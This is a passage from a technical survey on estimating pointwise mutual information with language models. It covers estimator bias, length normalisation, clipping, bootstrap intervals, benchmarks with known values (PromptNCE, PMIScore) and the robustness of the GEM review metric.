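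Xu, Zhao and colleagues give a bound on the estimation error, but it is of little use for long texts. They assume that every log-probability lies between −B and B. With 90% confidence, the error from a finite dataset is then at most a term for the complexity of V plus 2B√(2 log 20/N). With N = 10,000 pairs, the second term is 0.24 nats for labels whose log-probabilities stay above −5, and 24 nats for texts whose log-probabilities go down to −500.

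Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the average score of a subset isn't the subset's own usable information, because the models were fitted to the whole distribution. Similarly, the mean PMI over a subset isn't the MI within that subset. For example, if a dataset covers ten equally common topics, a system that reveals only the topic has a mean PMI of log 10, or 2.30 nats, on every topic, but its MI within each topic is zero.

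### A limit of 9 nats and a mean of 97

MI is never greater than the entropy of either variable, a rule that *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* also uses. The MI between an output and a prompt drawn uniformly from 10,000 distinct prompts therefore cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. Oyama and colleagues measured the blank-prompt mean of 97.3 nats in the previous section for a Tulu 3 model on 10,000 pairs, and it is more than ten times this limit.

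If those 10,000 prompts are the only ones that matter, the MI cannot exceed ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, so 97.3 can't be the MI. The unconditional divergence must exceed the conditional one by at least 88 nats, so most of the figure reflects how badly the model predicts the dataset's responses from an empty message. The same thing happens on a small scale in the two-input system with the blank prompt from the previous section, which the system answers by asking for a question 97% of the time. The unconditional divergence there is 3.55 nats and the mean PMI is 3.80 nats, although the MI cannot exceed 0.693 nats.

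If the prompts are a sample from a much larger population, an MI of 97 nats is possible. Prompts of 50 tokens at 2 nats each would have an entropy of 100 nats, and responses that restated them could contain nearly all of that information. But 10,000 pairs can't establish an MI that high without further assumptions, because the guaranteed lower bound from a dataset of that size can't exceed about 23 nats.

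Replacing an empty message with the prompt raises the log-probability that this model gives the dataset's response by 97.3 nats on average. This average doesn't measure how specific the model's own responses are. Oyama and colleagues define a model's MI as an average over responses that the model writes, but they estimate it from the responses in the dataset.

Comparisons between models need the same care. Oyama and colleagues report mean scores on text from two datasets of prompts and responses, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct, for four models before and after further training. The table gives the changes in nats.

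| Model after training | Training data | Mean PMI, Tulu 3 | Mean log p(y\|x), Tulu 3 | Mean PMI, Infinity | Mean log p(y\|x), Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | Tulu 3 | +2.4 | −24.0 | −7.2 | −32.1 |
| SmolTulu 1.7B | Tulu 3 | +34.3 | +108.4 | −3.8 | −34.5 |
| Teleut 7B | Tulu 3 | +5.7 | +43.3 | −6.2 | −9.9 |
| Infinity-Instruct Qwen2 7B | Infinity | −1.6 | +5.1 | +0.4 | +5.4 |

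Mean PMI rose in all four cases where the text matched the training data and fell in all four where it didn't. The conditional log-probability followed this pattern less closely. Oyama and colleagues see a fairly clear tendency in the PMI figures, though there are only four models and the smallest changes may be due to chance.

The first row compares two stages of the same model. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains it to imitate example responses, and DPO (direct preference optimization) then trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. From SFT to DPO, mean PMI on Tulu 3 text rose from 97.3 to 99.6, while the mean conditional log-probability fell from −125.7 to −149.7. The mean log-probability after an empty message must therefore have fallen by about 26 nats. PMI rose because this term fell slightly more than the conditional one, so the increase does not show that DPO made the model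 rely more on prompts. A paper that reports mean PMI should also report both terms, so that readers can see how each one changed.

### Long and short outputs

Evaluators deal with length in three ways. Some average the total PMI of each output, some divide each output's PMI by its number of tokens before averaging, and some divide the PMI of the whole dataset by its total number of tokens. The choice can decide which system wins:

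| System | Short output | Long output | Mean PMI | Mean PMI per token | Total PMI / total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 nats, 10 tokens | 50 nats, 100 tokens | 35 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| B | 24 nats, 20 tokens | 40 nats, 40 tokens | 32 | 1.10 | 1.07 |

System A has the higher mean PMI and the higher mean PMI per token, but System B scores well above it when total PMI is divided by total tokens. One of A's two outputs is short and has a PMI of 2 nats per token. It raises A's mean PMI per token because it is half of the outputs being averaged, but it has less effect on the pooled score because it contributes only 10 of A's 110 tokens.

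Only the mean of the totals estimates MI, and the limits and the bias formula above apply only to that mean. The two per-token figures measure how much information per token an output carries about its input.

Per-token scores tend to fall as outputs get longer, even when the extra text is good. Suppose the first 20 tokens of an answer identify the question and score 30 nats. The next 80 give sound advice that is predictable from the first 20, so the total stays near 30 and the per-token score drops from 1.5 to 0.3. Totals tend to rise with length instead, because a longer output has more chances to mention details of the input. Neither score measures whether the added text is worth reading.

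Per-token scores also depend on the tokenizer, so they can't be compared between scoring models that split text differently. Dividing by the number of characters instead avoids this. When systems share the same references, the unconditional term still cancels after dividing by each reference's length, but short references get more weight. In the earlier two-task example, A led B by 1.5 nats. If the two references had 200 and 40 tokens, B would lead on the mean per token, 0.16 to 0.15.

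The mean of the totals, reported with the average output length, is the natural main figure for a study of MI. If one system writes much longer outputs than another, it helps to compare them again on inputs where their outputs have similar lengths. The evaluator should choose how to handle length differences before seeing which system that choice favours.

### Outliers and clipping

A few extreme scores can change the mean a lot. If 999 pairs score 10 nats and a formatting error gives one pair −2,000, the mean is 7.99. Reading the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring pairs takes a few minutes and often reveals the kinds of mistakes described in the section on the conditional term.

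The clipping that Oyama and colleagues use, which raises the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a threshold, can change PMI in either direction. They set a separate threshold for each of the two terms, using all models and texts together. Suppose the two thresholds are −600 and −900:

| log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | PMI | PMI after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −700 | −950 | 250 | 300 |
| −1,400 | −1,450 | 50 | 300 |
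| −550 | −1,000 | 450 | 350 |

Any output below both thresholds gets a PMI of 300, whatever its real score. Log-probabilities fall with length, so this mostly affects the longest outputs. The thresholds also depend on which models are in the study, so adding a model that predicts very badly lowers them and changes the other models' scores.

Clipping the PMI itself is easier to interpret, but the average still doesn't estimate MI. Replacing negative scores with zero is the worst choice. It would raise the mean in the two-input example from 0.253 to 0.392, because it removes the negative scores of wrong answers, which belong in the average. Medians and clipped means are useful checks on the ordinary mean. If they rank the systems differently than the mean does, a few outputs determine the result, and the evaluator should look at those outputs.

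When a run fails for one system, the evaluator should drop that pair for every system, because dropping only the failed runs would leave each system with a different set of inputs. In their comparison of blank and shuffled prompts, Oyama and colleagues removed all 309 pairs for which at least one log-probability was invalid.

### Uncertainty intervals

Some inputs produce far higher PMI than others, so a comparison of two systems should give both the same inputs and use the difference between their scores on each one. A paired bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the mean difference. It draws as many inputs as the dataset contains, at random with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those averages.

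```
def paired_interval(scores_a, scores_b, rounds=10000):
    diffs = [a - b for a, b in zip(scores_a, scores_b)]
    means = sorted(mean(choices(diffs, k=len(diffs)))
                   for _ in range(rounds))
    return means[int(0.025 * rounds)], means[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

Pairing can make the confidence interval much narrower. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 500 inputs, each system's scores have a standard deviation of 40 nats, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. If A's mean score is 2.4 nats higher than B's, the paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 4.0. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give an interval from −2.6 to 7.4, which includes zero, so A's lead could be due to chance.

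The bootstrap should resample the units that the evaluator sampled independently. If a dataset has five questions about each of 100 documents, it should draw documents and keep each document's questions together. For a ratio such as total PMI over total tokens, it should draw inputs and recompute the ratio each time. Shuffled-input estimates add another source of random variation because many pairs share the same shuffled inputs. Repeating the analysis with new shuffles shows how much this variation affects the result.

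These intervals cover only the choice of inputs, so they don't reveal the bias of the mean.

Oyama and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their mean PMIs, and their bootstrap intervals for correlations resample models instead of prompts. The smaller changes in mean PMI may not recur with other prompts if the change varies a lot from prompt to prompt. If its standard deviation were 50 nats, the standard error over 10,000 prompts would be 0.5 nats. The 2.4-nat rise after DPO would then be nearly five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, but the 0.4-nat rise for the Infinity-Instruct model would be less than one.

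### More inputs or more samples per input

An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of outputs has to choose between many inputs with one output each and fewer inputs with several. With N inputs and M outputs for each, the variance of the mean is

(variance between inputs)/N + (average variance within an input)/(N × M).

Oyama and colleagues derive this for the squared log-probability differences they use to measure distances between models, and the same reasoning applies to mean PMI. Extra outputs for the same input reduce only the second part. For a fixed total number of outputs, one output per input is best whenever inputs differ in their average score.

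If the variance of the scores is 400 between inputs and 100 within them, a hundred inputs with one output each give a standard error of 2.24 nats. Sampling ten outputs for each input lowers it only to 2.02, while sampling the same total of 1,000 outputs from 1,000 inputs lowers it to 0.71. More samples per input make sense when no more inputs are available, or when the evaluator wants to know how much a system's outputs vary for the same input. The second case requires at least two outputs per input, and the bootstrap should keep each input's outputs together.

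### Other quantities under the same name

Some papers also report figures as MI that aren't averages of PMI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* to estimate how well a model understands the better and the worse response to a query. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position in a response and average it over the response, once without the query and once with it. They call the difference between the two averages mutual information.

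Differences of entropies give MI when the entropies are those of complete outputs under the true distributions. Zhao and colleagues instead average over the tokens of a single response, and their calculation never uses the probability of the token that actually comes next. In the museum example, the entropy after "It opens at" is the same whether the next word is "noon" or "midnight", so the opening time affects the score only through the tokens that follow it. PMI would use the probability of the word itself. The entropy difference may still be a helpful training signal, which is how Zhao and colleagues use it, but it can't show whether a particular answer fits its question.

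Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, subtract the average conditional log-probability of shuffled pairs from that of matched pairs. This is the average-of-logarithms calculation described in the previous section as a mistake when the result is meant to be PMI. They use it as an upper bound on MI and prove that it is one if the conditional probabilities are exact. They also show that, with an approximate model whose conditional divergence is at most ε, the result is either still an upper bound or within ε of the MI. The bound can be very loose. In the two-input example, the overconfident model above doubles it from 0.584 to 1.168.

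Oyama and colleagues also try half the variance of the PMI scores as a rough proxy. This approximation assumes that outputs depend only weakly on inputs. Across 26 models, its correlation with mean PMI was only 0.151, even though both used the same shuffled-input estimates.

The table gives all four quantities for the two-input system, first with the exact unconditional probabilities and then with the blank prompt that usually produces "Please enter a question".

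| Quantity | Exact p(y) | Blank prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean PMI | 0.253 | 3.803 |
| Entropy without the input minus entropy with it | 0.253 | −0.634 |
| Half the variance of PMI | 0.174 | 0.247 |
| Mean log p(y\|x), matched minus shuffled | 0.584 | 0.584 |

The entropy difference agrees with mean PMI when the probabilities are exact, but the two move in opposite directions with the blank prompt. The model assigns very high probability to its own reply to an empty message, which makes the entropy low and the real outputs very improbable. The matched-minus-shuffled figure stays the same because every run it uses has an input.

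Chen and colleagues used this to study how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second. They scored old books and Wikipedia articles with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For mean PMI they needed the probability of the second half alone. The second half often starts mid-sentence, but a model given only a start token predicts the beginning of a text. They corrected the first two tokens, where most of the error arises, using counts of short word sequences. They then repeated the analysis with Cheng and colleagues' formula, which avoids the problem. With both methods, the information grew as a power of the passage length, though Chen and colleagues think both probably underestimate how fast it grows.

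## How close the estimates come to known values

The bias of mean PMI depends on the true distribution of inputs and outputs, which nobody knows for ordinary text. To test an estimator, researchers need data where they know the true PMI. They can ask many people the same question and count the answers, as Woodrow and Piech did, or invent a joint distribution and write texts to match it.

### True PMI from counts of human answers

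Woodrow and Piech used three datasets in which several people had responded to each item. p(y|x) is the share of item x's respondents who gave answer y, and p(y) is the share of all responses in the dataset that were y.

| Dataset | Input | Output | Variance ratio | Rank correlation of true PMI with base rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | A cue word | The first word that comes to mind | 3.9 | 0.86 |
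| GoEmotions | A Reddit comment | One of 28 emotions | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI | Two sentences | Whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The variance ratio is the variance of log p(y) across pairs divided by the variance of log p(y|x). PMI is log p(y|x) minus log p(y), so the term that varies more has more influence on the ranking. ChaosNLI has only three labels, all fairly common, so log p(y) hardly varies and the ranking depends on log p(y|x). The word-association dataset has 10,469 possible answers. Woodrow and Piech's prompt for it puts the base rates of very common answers, such as WATER, as high as 0.01 and those of rare ones as low as 0.000001, a range of 9.2 nats in log p(y).

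The last column shows the result of ranking pairs by the true base rates, ignoring the inputs. On word associations, this gives a correlation of 0.86, so an estimator could do well there without using the cue. A high score on ChaosNLI is better evidence that an estimator has related the output to the input.

The "true" values are themselves estimates. Each ChaosNLI item has 100 annotators, so a share of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. GoEmotions has only three to five raters per comment. With three raters, the share for any emotion that someone chose must be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfect estimator's correlation with these shares would be well below 1.

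### Token log-probabilities

Woodrow and Piech tested each method on 500 pairs per dataset, separate from the 200 they used to develop their prompts. For the conditional term, they compared token log-probabilities from two sizes of Llama 3.1 with PromptNCE, their method for having a chat model state probabilities in words. The figures are rank correlations with the human p(y|x).

| Method | Word associations | ChaosNLI | GoEmotions |
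|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Token log-probabilities, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| PromptNCE, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

As Woodrow and Piech write, PromptNCE has the highest correlation on all three datasets, but its lead over the 70-billion-parameter model is only 0.02 on word associations and 0.01 on GoEmotions. Correlations from 500 pairs typically have standard errors of about 0.04 here, so only the lead on ChaosNLI is clear. Even that lead may come from the difference in models, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B differ in much more than how they report probabilities. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer stated probabilities to log-probabilities from an equally good model, but it is strong evidence against using the 8-billion-parameter model to score single pairs.

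A test on unfinished sentences gave a similar result. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared how often people chose each word to continue a sentence with the word's probability under Pythia, a family of open models. The rank correlation was 0.485. On average, the model's probabilities were about right for words that almost nobody or almost everybody chose, and too low for those in between.

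Errors of this kind can change the PMI ranking even when they preserve the order of the conditional probabilities. Suppose two pairs have conditional log-probabilities of −1 and −2 and unconditional ones of −3 and −5, so their PMIs are 2 and 3. If a model estimates the conditional terms as −1 and −5, their order is still right, but the PMIs become 2 and 0, and the ranking reverses. A good rank correlation for the conditional term therefore doesn't guarantee one for PMI.

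Language models' probabilities are often too extreme. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier work which found that token probabilities for survey answers are usually much more concentrated on a few options than people's answers. It also cites a comparison in which asking the model to write out the whole distribution worked better, and it uses that method.

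### Asking a chat model for the probabilities

Woodrow and Piech compared five ways of asking a chat model for probabilities, the fallback when a service returns no log-probabilities for supplied text.

The simplest method is to define PMI in the prompt and ask for its value. Another is to ask two questions, such as "what share of people would answer PUSH to this cue?" and "what share would answer PUSH across all cues?", and subtract the logarithm of the second answer from that of the first. The other three methods ask the model to divide probability among a list of candidate answers. One uses that probability alone as the score, and another also subtracts an estimated base rate.

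A list that leaves out most of the possible answers distorts the probabilities, because they have to add up to one. Suppose 1% of people answer PULL to the cue SHOVE, and the list contains PULL, TABLE, RIVER, HONEST and LEMON. PULL is by far the most likely of the five, so a good model might give it a probability of 0.96. If its base rate is 0.0002, the estimated PMI is log(0.96/0.0002), or 8.48 nats, while the true value is log(0.01/0.0002), or 3.91 nats.

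PromptNCE adds an entry called OTHER for every answer that isn't on the list. The steps are:

1. Put the correct answer on a list with a few others from the dataset, and add OTHER.
2. Tell the model what the human experiment was and that the list is incomplete, and ask for a probability for every entry, adding up to one.
3. In a separate prompt, ask for the answer's base rate, with a few example inputs and answers to show what the dataset is like.
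4. Subtract the logarithm of the base rate from the logarithm of the answer's probability.

In the example, a model that accurately predicted people's responses would assign a probability of 0.01 to PULL and nearly all the rest to OTHER. Woodrow and Piech prove that including OTHER as an option recovers the correct p(y|x) if the model's judgments are the best possible, whereas a list without it recovers only the probability of y relative to the other candidates.

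In practice OTHER helped less than this suggests. When Woodrow and Piech gave three of the methods the same base-rate prompt and, where they used a list, at most five candidates, the rank correlations with true PMI for Claude Sonnet 4 were close together:

| Source of the conditional term | Word associations | ChaosNLI | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate question about one answer | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
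| A closed list | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| A list with OTHER (PromptNCE) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03. On ChaosNLI, a list does better than a separate question, but the three labels there are the only possible answers, so none fall under OTHER. On GoEmotions, a closed list does slightly worse than the other two methods. The closed-list prompt describes each rater as choosing exactly one emotion, although raters could choose several, so the wording may cause some of the error on that dataset.

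On GoEmotions, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 20 lowered PromptNCE's correlation from 0.56 to 0.47 and the average probability assigned to OTHER from 0.34 to 0.11.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't remove the errors in its estimates. Woodrow and Piech asked GPT-5.2 ten times for the conditional probabilities of 50 word pairs. The ten rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only 0.43 with the human data, and averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the human data to just 0.44. An evaluator who checks only that repeated scores agree would be far too confident in them.

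Stated probabilities also tend to fall on a few round numbers, which produces ties. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reduces the ties by using the probabilities of the digits. If a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, and the second an equal chance of being 5 or 0, the refined figure is 86 + 2.5 = 88.5. The refined figures separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than either the stated numbers or the ordinary token probabilities. The method needs log-probabilities only for generated tokens, so it works with some services that can't score a supplied text. For PMI, rounding matters most near zero, since stating 0.01 when the right figure is 0.001 adds 2.3 nats to the log-probability.

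### How much the base rates matter

Replacing the estimated base rates with the true ones raised PromptNCE's correlation on word associations from 0.70 to 0.88. On ChaosNLI the same change had almost no effect, as expected from the variance ratio. Evaluators with enough labelled data to count base rates should therefore do so before improving their prompts.

However, 0.88 is only slightly above the 0.86 from true base rates alone, so Claude's judgments about the cue added almost nothing to the ranking. On GoEmotions, they made the ranking worse. In a version of the test with 25 candidates, true base rates combined with estimated conditional probabilities gave correlations between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on the method, while the base rates alone gave 0.77. Any new estimator should be compared with base rates alone, because a correlation of 0.7 can seem good even when a ranking that ignores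 the input does better.

Part of the problem was that the model's probabilities were on the wrong scale. Woodrow and Piech used the 200 development pairs to fit a rising curve that converted the model's probabilities into human ones, then applied it to the 500 test pairs. With curves for both terms, PromptNCE's correlation with PMI rose from 0.47 to 0.67 on GoEmotions and from 0.69 to 0.76 on word associations. A rising curve can't change the order of the conditional probabilities, so the gain came from putting the two terms on the right scale before subtracting. This correction needs pairs with known PMI, which an evaluator of essays or summaries won't have.

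### The summaries that scored below chance

GEM ranked the student summaries badly, though these longer texts have no true PMI to compare its scores with. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, GEM scored the teacher's summary above a generic one in only 27.3% of comparisons on code the teacher had read and 18.4% on later code. PromptNCE did so in 88.0% and 73.5%, respectively.

Random errors would pull a method towards 50%, but GEM's results are well below that. Even if each student counted only once, 27.3% would be more than four standard errors below chance. Since the unconditional term cancels here, something in the teacher's summaries must have consistently lowered the log-probability of the students' code.

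The small scoring model is a likely cause, since the 8-billion-parameter model did much worse than the larger one on all three datasets in Woodrow and Piech's own benchmark. But a weak model alone would explain results near 50%, not below it, so something else must be lowering them.

The following explanations are conjectures. The teacher's summary might describe what a student does not understand, and the phrase "has not yet grasped loops" may make code with loops more probable. A detailed summary may also concentrate the model's probability on fewer continuations, which lowers the probability of everything the student did differently. Finally, the two summaries differ in style, and a small effect of style on every token can outweigh a large effect of content on a few. Suppose that, compared with the generic summary, the teacher's summary raises the log-probability of five content-related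 tokens by 1 nat each and lowers that of the other 295 by 0.03 nats each. The program's total log-probability is then 3.85 nats lower with the teacher's summary.

PromptNCE is less affected by summaries that make all code less probable, because the model judges which of several programs belongs to the student and the effect applies to every candidate. Woodrow and Piech attribute its success instead to the OTHER option, which allows for the many programs students might write that a short list can't include. An earlier version of their study, with 20 students, gives this explanation some support. In comparisons on later code, PromptNCE scored the teacher's summary higher 70.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the closed list, which has no OTHER option.

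An evaluator with log-probabilities can get similar protection by scoring each program after the teacher's summaries of other students instead of after a generic summary. All the summaries then have the same author and style, so a higher score for the right one must come from its content. If GEM still did badly in this test, the problem would be how the model interprets the summaries. Running the original comparison with a larger scoring model would test the other possible cause, and a table of PMI by token would show whether the loss is spread across the program or concentrated in a few places.

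### Training a network on matched and mismatched pairs

Guo and colleagues avoid token probabilities altogether. Their method, PMIScore, trains a small network to tell real pairs of context and reply from pairs that someone has shuffled. A language model first reads the context and reply together and turns them into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network converts the embedding into a score s, and training maximises

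(average of s over matched pairs) − (average of eˢ over mismatched pairs).

The best score for each pair is its PMI. In the two-input example, input 1 with output a makes up 0.35 of matched pairs and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of mismatched ones. With score s, the pair contributes 0.35s − 0.20eˢ, which is highest when eˢ = 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, so the best score is log 1.75, or 0.560, as before. The network does not require p(y), because the mismatched pairs show how often each reply and context would be paired by chance.

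To test this, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 contexts and 20 replies and chose how often each context should occur with each reply. They drew 5,000 pairs, had a language model paraphrase them, and kept 20% for testing. In the "diagonal" version each context goes mainly with one reply, and in the "block" version groups of contexts go with groups of replies. These are the results with embeddings from the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3:

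| Method | Block, correlation | Block, squared error | Diagonal, correlation | Diagonal, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.811 | 0.337 | 0.659 | 1.769 |
| MINE | 0.808 | 0.398 | 0.637 | 7.802 |
| InfoNCE | 0.750 | 0.702 | 0.598 | 2.397 |
| Kernel density | 0.632 | 2.533 | 0.594 | 5.115 |
| Prompting (MEEP) | 0.191 | 2.789 | 0.321 | 5.231 |

MINE and InfoNCE train the same network with different objectives. Kernel density estimation compares how crowded the embeddings are near a pair, and MEEP prompts a language model to rate how engaging the reply is.

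PMIScore's typical error, the square root of the squared error, is 0.58 nats in the block version and 1.33 in the diagonal one. With 20 contexts, the MI can't exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats, so 1.33 is a large error. The results also depend heavily on the embedding model. With the smallest Qwen3, PMIScore's correlation in the block version fell to 0.470, below MINE's 0.533.

PMIScore has a lower squared error partly because MINE and InfoNCE scores can be off by an unknown constant. Adding 5 to every score leaves both methods' objectives unchanged, so training doesn't fix the overall level. Guo and colleagues point this out for InfoNCE. Subtracting the logarithm of the average of eˢ over mismatched pairs from MINE's scores would set their level and might remove much of their error in the table.

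A third version of the test made contexts and replies independent, so every true PMI should be zero. PMIScore's typical error was about 0.5 nats. Guo and colleagues also report correlations of 0.02 to 0.11 for this version. Correlation is undefined when all the true values are equal, so their target values must have varied slightly.

The PMIScore paper objects that a language model's log-probabilities reflect text in general instead of the conversations under study, respond too much to surface features of the context, and favour short replies. Subtracting the unconditional term addresses much of the last objection. The first is a fair criticism of blank prompts, and a shuffled-input estimate partly addresses it. The table doesn't include scores computed from log-probabilities, so the tests can't show whether PMIScore is more accurate than those scores.

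Guo and colleagues also trained the network on real dialogues, using 3,000 pairs per language. With the same Qwen3 model, a randomly chosen real English reply scored higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one 95.2% of the time, the same rate as with InfoNCE. The rate for Chinese was 88.4%. They also report correlations with human ratings of relevance.

Some of the mismatched replies came from elsewhere in the same dialogue, which makes the task harder but means the score no longer estimates PMI. Suppose a reply is 100 times as likely in this dialogue as in dialogues overall, both as the real answer and at other points. Its PMI is log 100, or 4.61 nats. If one mismatched reply in four comes from the same dialogue, as the paper's appendix describes, the network instead learns log[100/(0.75 + 0.25 × 100)], or 1.36 nats. It would learn PMI if all mismatched replies came from other dialogues.

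### Building texts with a known amount of information

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) builds pairs of real texts that share a known amount of information. It pairs random items from the same class, for example two positive film reviews. If the two reviews share only their class, and positive and negative reviews are equally common, the MI is exactly 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. Switching the class of the second item with a fixed probability lowers the MI. With a 10% chance of switching, a pair from the same class has a PMI of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nats, a pair from different classes has a PMI of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 nats, and the MI is 0.368 nats. Combining several independent bits gives higher MI values.

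Trained estimators have done reasonably well on such data. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested them on film reviews and other data with 2 to 10 bits of MI, in batches of 64. Its own method, a modified InfoNCE, followed the true values most closely. Ordinary InfoNCE can't exceed 6 bits at that batch size, so it couldn't have reached the higher values. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025), five estimators applied to embedded film reviews gave estimates between 0.91 and 2.01 for a true MI of about 2.1.

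The same construction would make a good test for log-probabilities. An evaluator could score one review with and without the other in the prompt, then compare the difference in log-probability with the known value, 0.588 or −1.609. Both prompts should mention that the text is a film review, or the difference will include the effect of the added review revealing this. Reviews of the same film should never be paired, because they share far more than their class.

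### What is still unknown about long texts

None of these tests compares log-probability PMI with a true value for long free text. The human data cover single words and labels, the invented dialogues have at most 3 nats of MI, and the student summaries have no true values. A mean PMI such as the 97.3 nats that Oyama and colleagues measured is far outside the tested range. PMIScore can't produce a value that large because it limits every score to between −20 and 20.

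PMI estimates that are accurate for labels may be less accurate for long texts. Both log p(y|x) and log p(y) grow in magnitude with length, so PMI becomes a small difference between two large numbers. If log p(y|x) is −480 and log p(y) is −500, a 2% error in log p(y) changes the PMI from 20 to 10 or 30. The two terms also mostly rise and fall together, so the ratio of their variances will usually be near 1 and is little help in telling which term has more effect on the ranking.

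One known value does exist for every dataset. If the unconditional term is right, the average of e^PMI over randomly mismatched pairs is 1, because

Σ p(x) p(y) × p(y|x)/p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) = 1.

In the two-input system with the poor blank prompt, the average of e^PMI is 36. In the five-input example, the blank prompt gives the four mismatched pairs scores of −10, −5, 25 and −25, and the average is about 18 billion. When the unconditional term is correct, the chance of an average above 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an average this large is strong evidence that the blank prompt gives the output too low a probability.

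A low average is much weaker evidence that the prompt is sound, because a few rare pairs may account for most of the true average and a small sample will probably miss them. The check also can't detect errors in the conditional term, and a shuffled-input estimate passes automatically when the same pairs are used for both the estimate and the check. For a blank prompt or a domain premise, the check requires no extra work once the evaluator has scored some outputs after other inputs.

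## Agreement with human ratings and resistance to manipulation

The true PMI of a long text is unknown, so the usual test of a score is whether it agrees with people's ratings. Another test is whether someone can raise the score without improving the text. Xu and colleagues ran both tests on GEM, which scores a review by how much it raises the log-probability of another review of the same work.

### An instructor's grades

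The first test used the roughly 180 student reviews of project proposals mentioned earlier. An instructor graded each review A, B or C. The scoring model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Score | Rank correlation with the grades |
|---|---|
| GEM-raw (no rewriting) | 0.300 |
| GEM (GPT-4o first rewrites both reviews) | 0.431 |
| GEM-S (an abstract in both prompts as well) | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.537 |
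| BERTScore | −0.061 |
| Log-probability of the candidate given the reference | −0.511 |

With this many reviews, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the data can't show whether GEM-S or the judge agrees more closely with the instructor.

The last score in the table appears to fall with every extra token, so its strong negative correlation suggests that longer reviews got better grades. If so, a word count might have done about as well as the judge. Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison, which any test of a score against human ratings should include.

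GEM's correlation also depends on which model does the rewriting. It fell to 0.274 when Llama 3.2 90B replaced GPT-4o, which is lower than with no rewriting.

The evidence for PMI is weaker for chatbot replies. Ren and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood in the FED dialogue metric with conditional PMI, which raised the metric's average correlation with human ratings by 60.5%, but only to 0.239.

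### Shortened, rephrased and padded reviews

For the second test, Xu and colleagues took 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and three human reviews of each. One review was the candidate and the other two were references. They altered the candidate in six ways and measured how many standard deviations its mean score changed. The first three alterations remove information, so they should lower the score, while the other three add none and so shouldn't raise it.

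| Alteration | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.401 | −0.409 | −1.290 |
| Delete, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.308 | −0.206 | −0.417 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | −0.191 | −0.566 | +0.715 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.058 | −0.046 | +0.187 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.107 | −0.114 | +0.104 |
| Add fixed filler sentences | −0.063 | −0.070 | +0.105 |

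The judge was much more sensitive to deleted sentences, but it preferred reviews by a model that had not been given the paper. GEM-S penalised those reviews most, as expected, because both of its prompts include the abstract.

Much of GEM's resistance to filler and rephrasing probably comes from the rewriting step, which gives every review the same form. Results for GEM-raw would settle this, but its published row gives the same three figures for the first three alterations and the last three, presumably by mistake. When Llama 3.2 90B was the rewriter, filler raised GEM by 0.138 standard deviations and Llama's rephrasing raised it by 0.124, which supports this explanation.

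Xu and colleagues repeated the tests on Yelp reviews of 300 restaurants and added one in which they replaced each review with a review of a different restaurant. This lowered GEM by 0.516 standard deviations and the judge's score by 0.204. GEM did better than the judge, but its drop was modest for a review of the wrong restaurant. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen review of the right restaurant would outscore a randomly chosen misplaced one only about 64% of the time. GEM can therefore compare averages over hundreds of reviews but not grade a single review.

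### Why rewriting shouldn't help, and how it can

The theoretical case for GEM's robustness is the data-processing inequality. Let c′ be a rewritten version of candidate c, produced without another look at the task or the reference r. The chain rule splits the information that c and c′ together give about r in two ways:

MI(c, c′; r) = MI(c; r) + MI(c′; r|c) = MI(c′; r) + MI(c; r|c′).

Someone who already has c learns nothing more about r from c′, so MI(c′; r|c) is zero. MI(c; r|c′) can't be negative. Therefore MI(c′; r) is at most MI(c; r), and no rewriting of this kind can raise the true MI.

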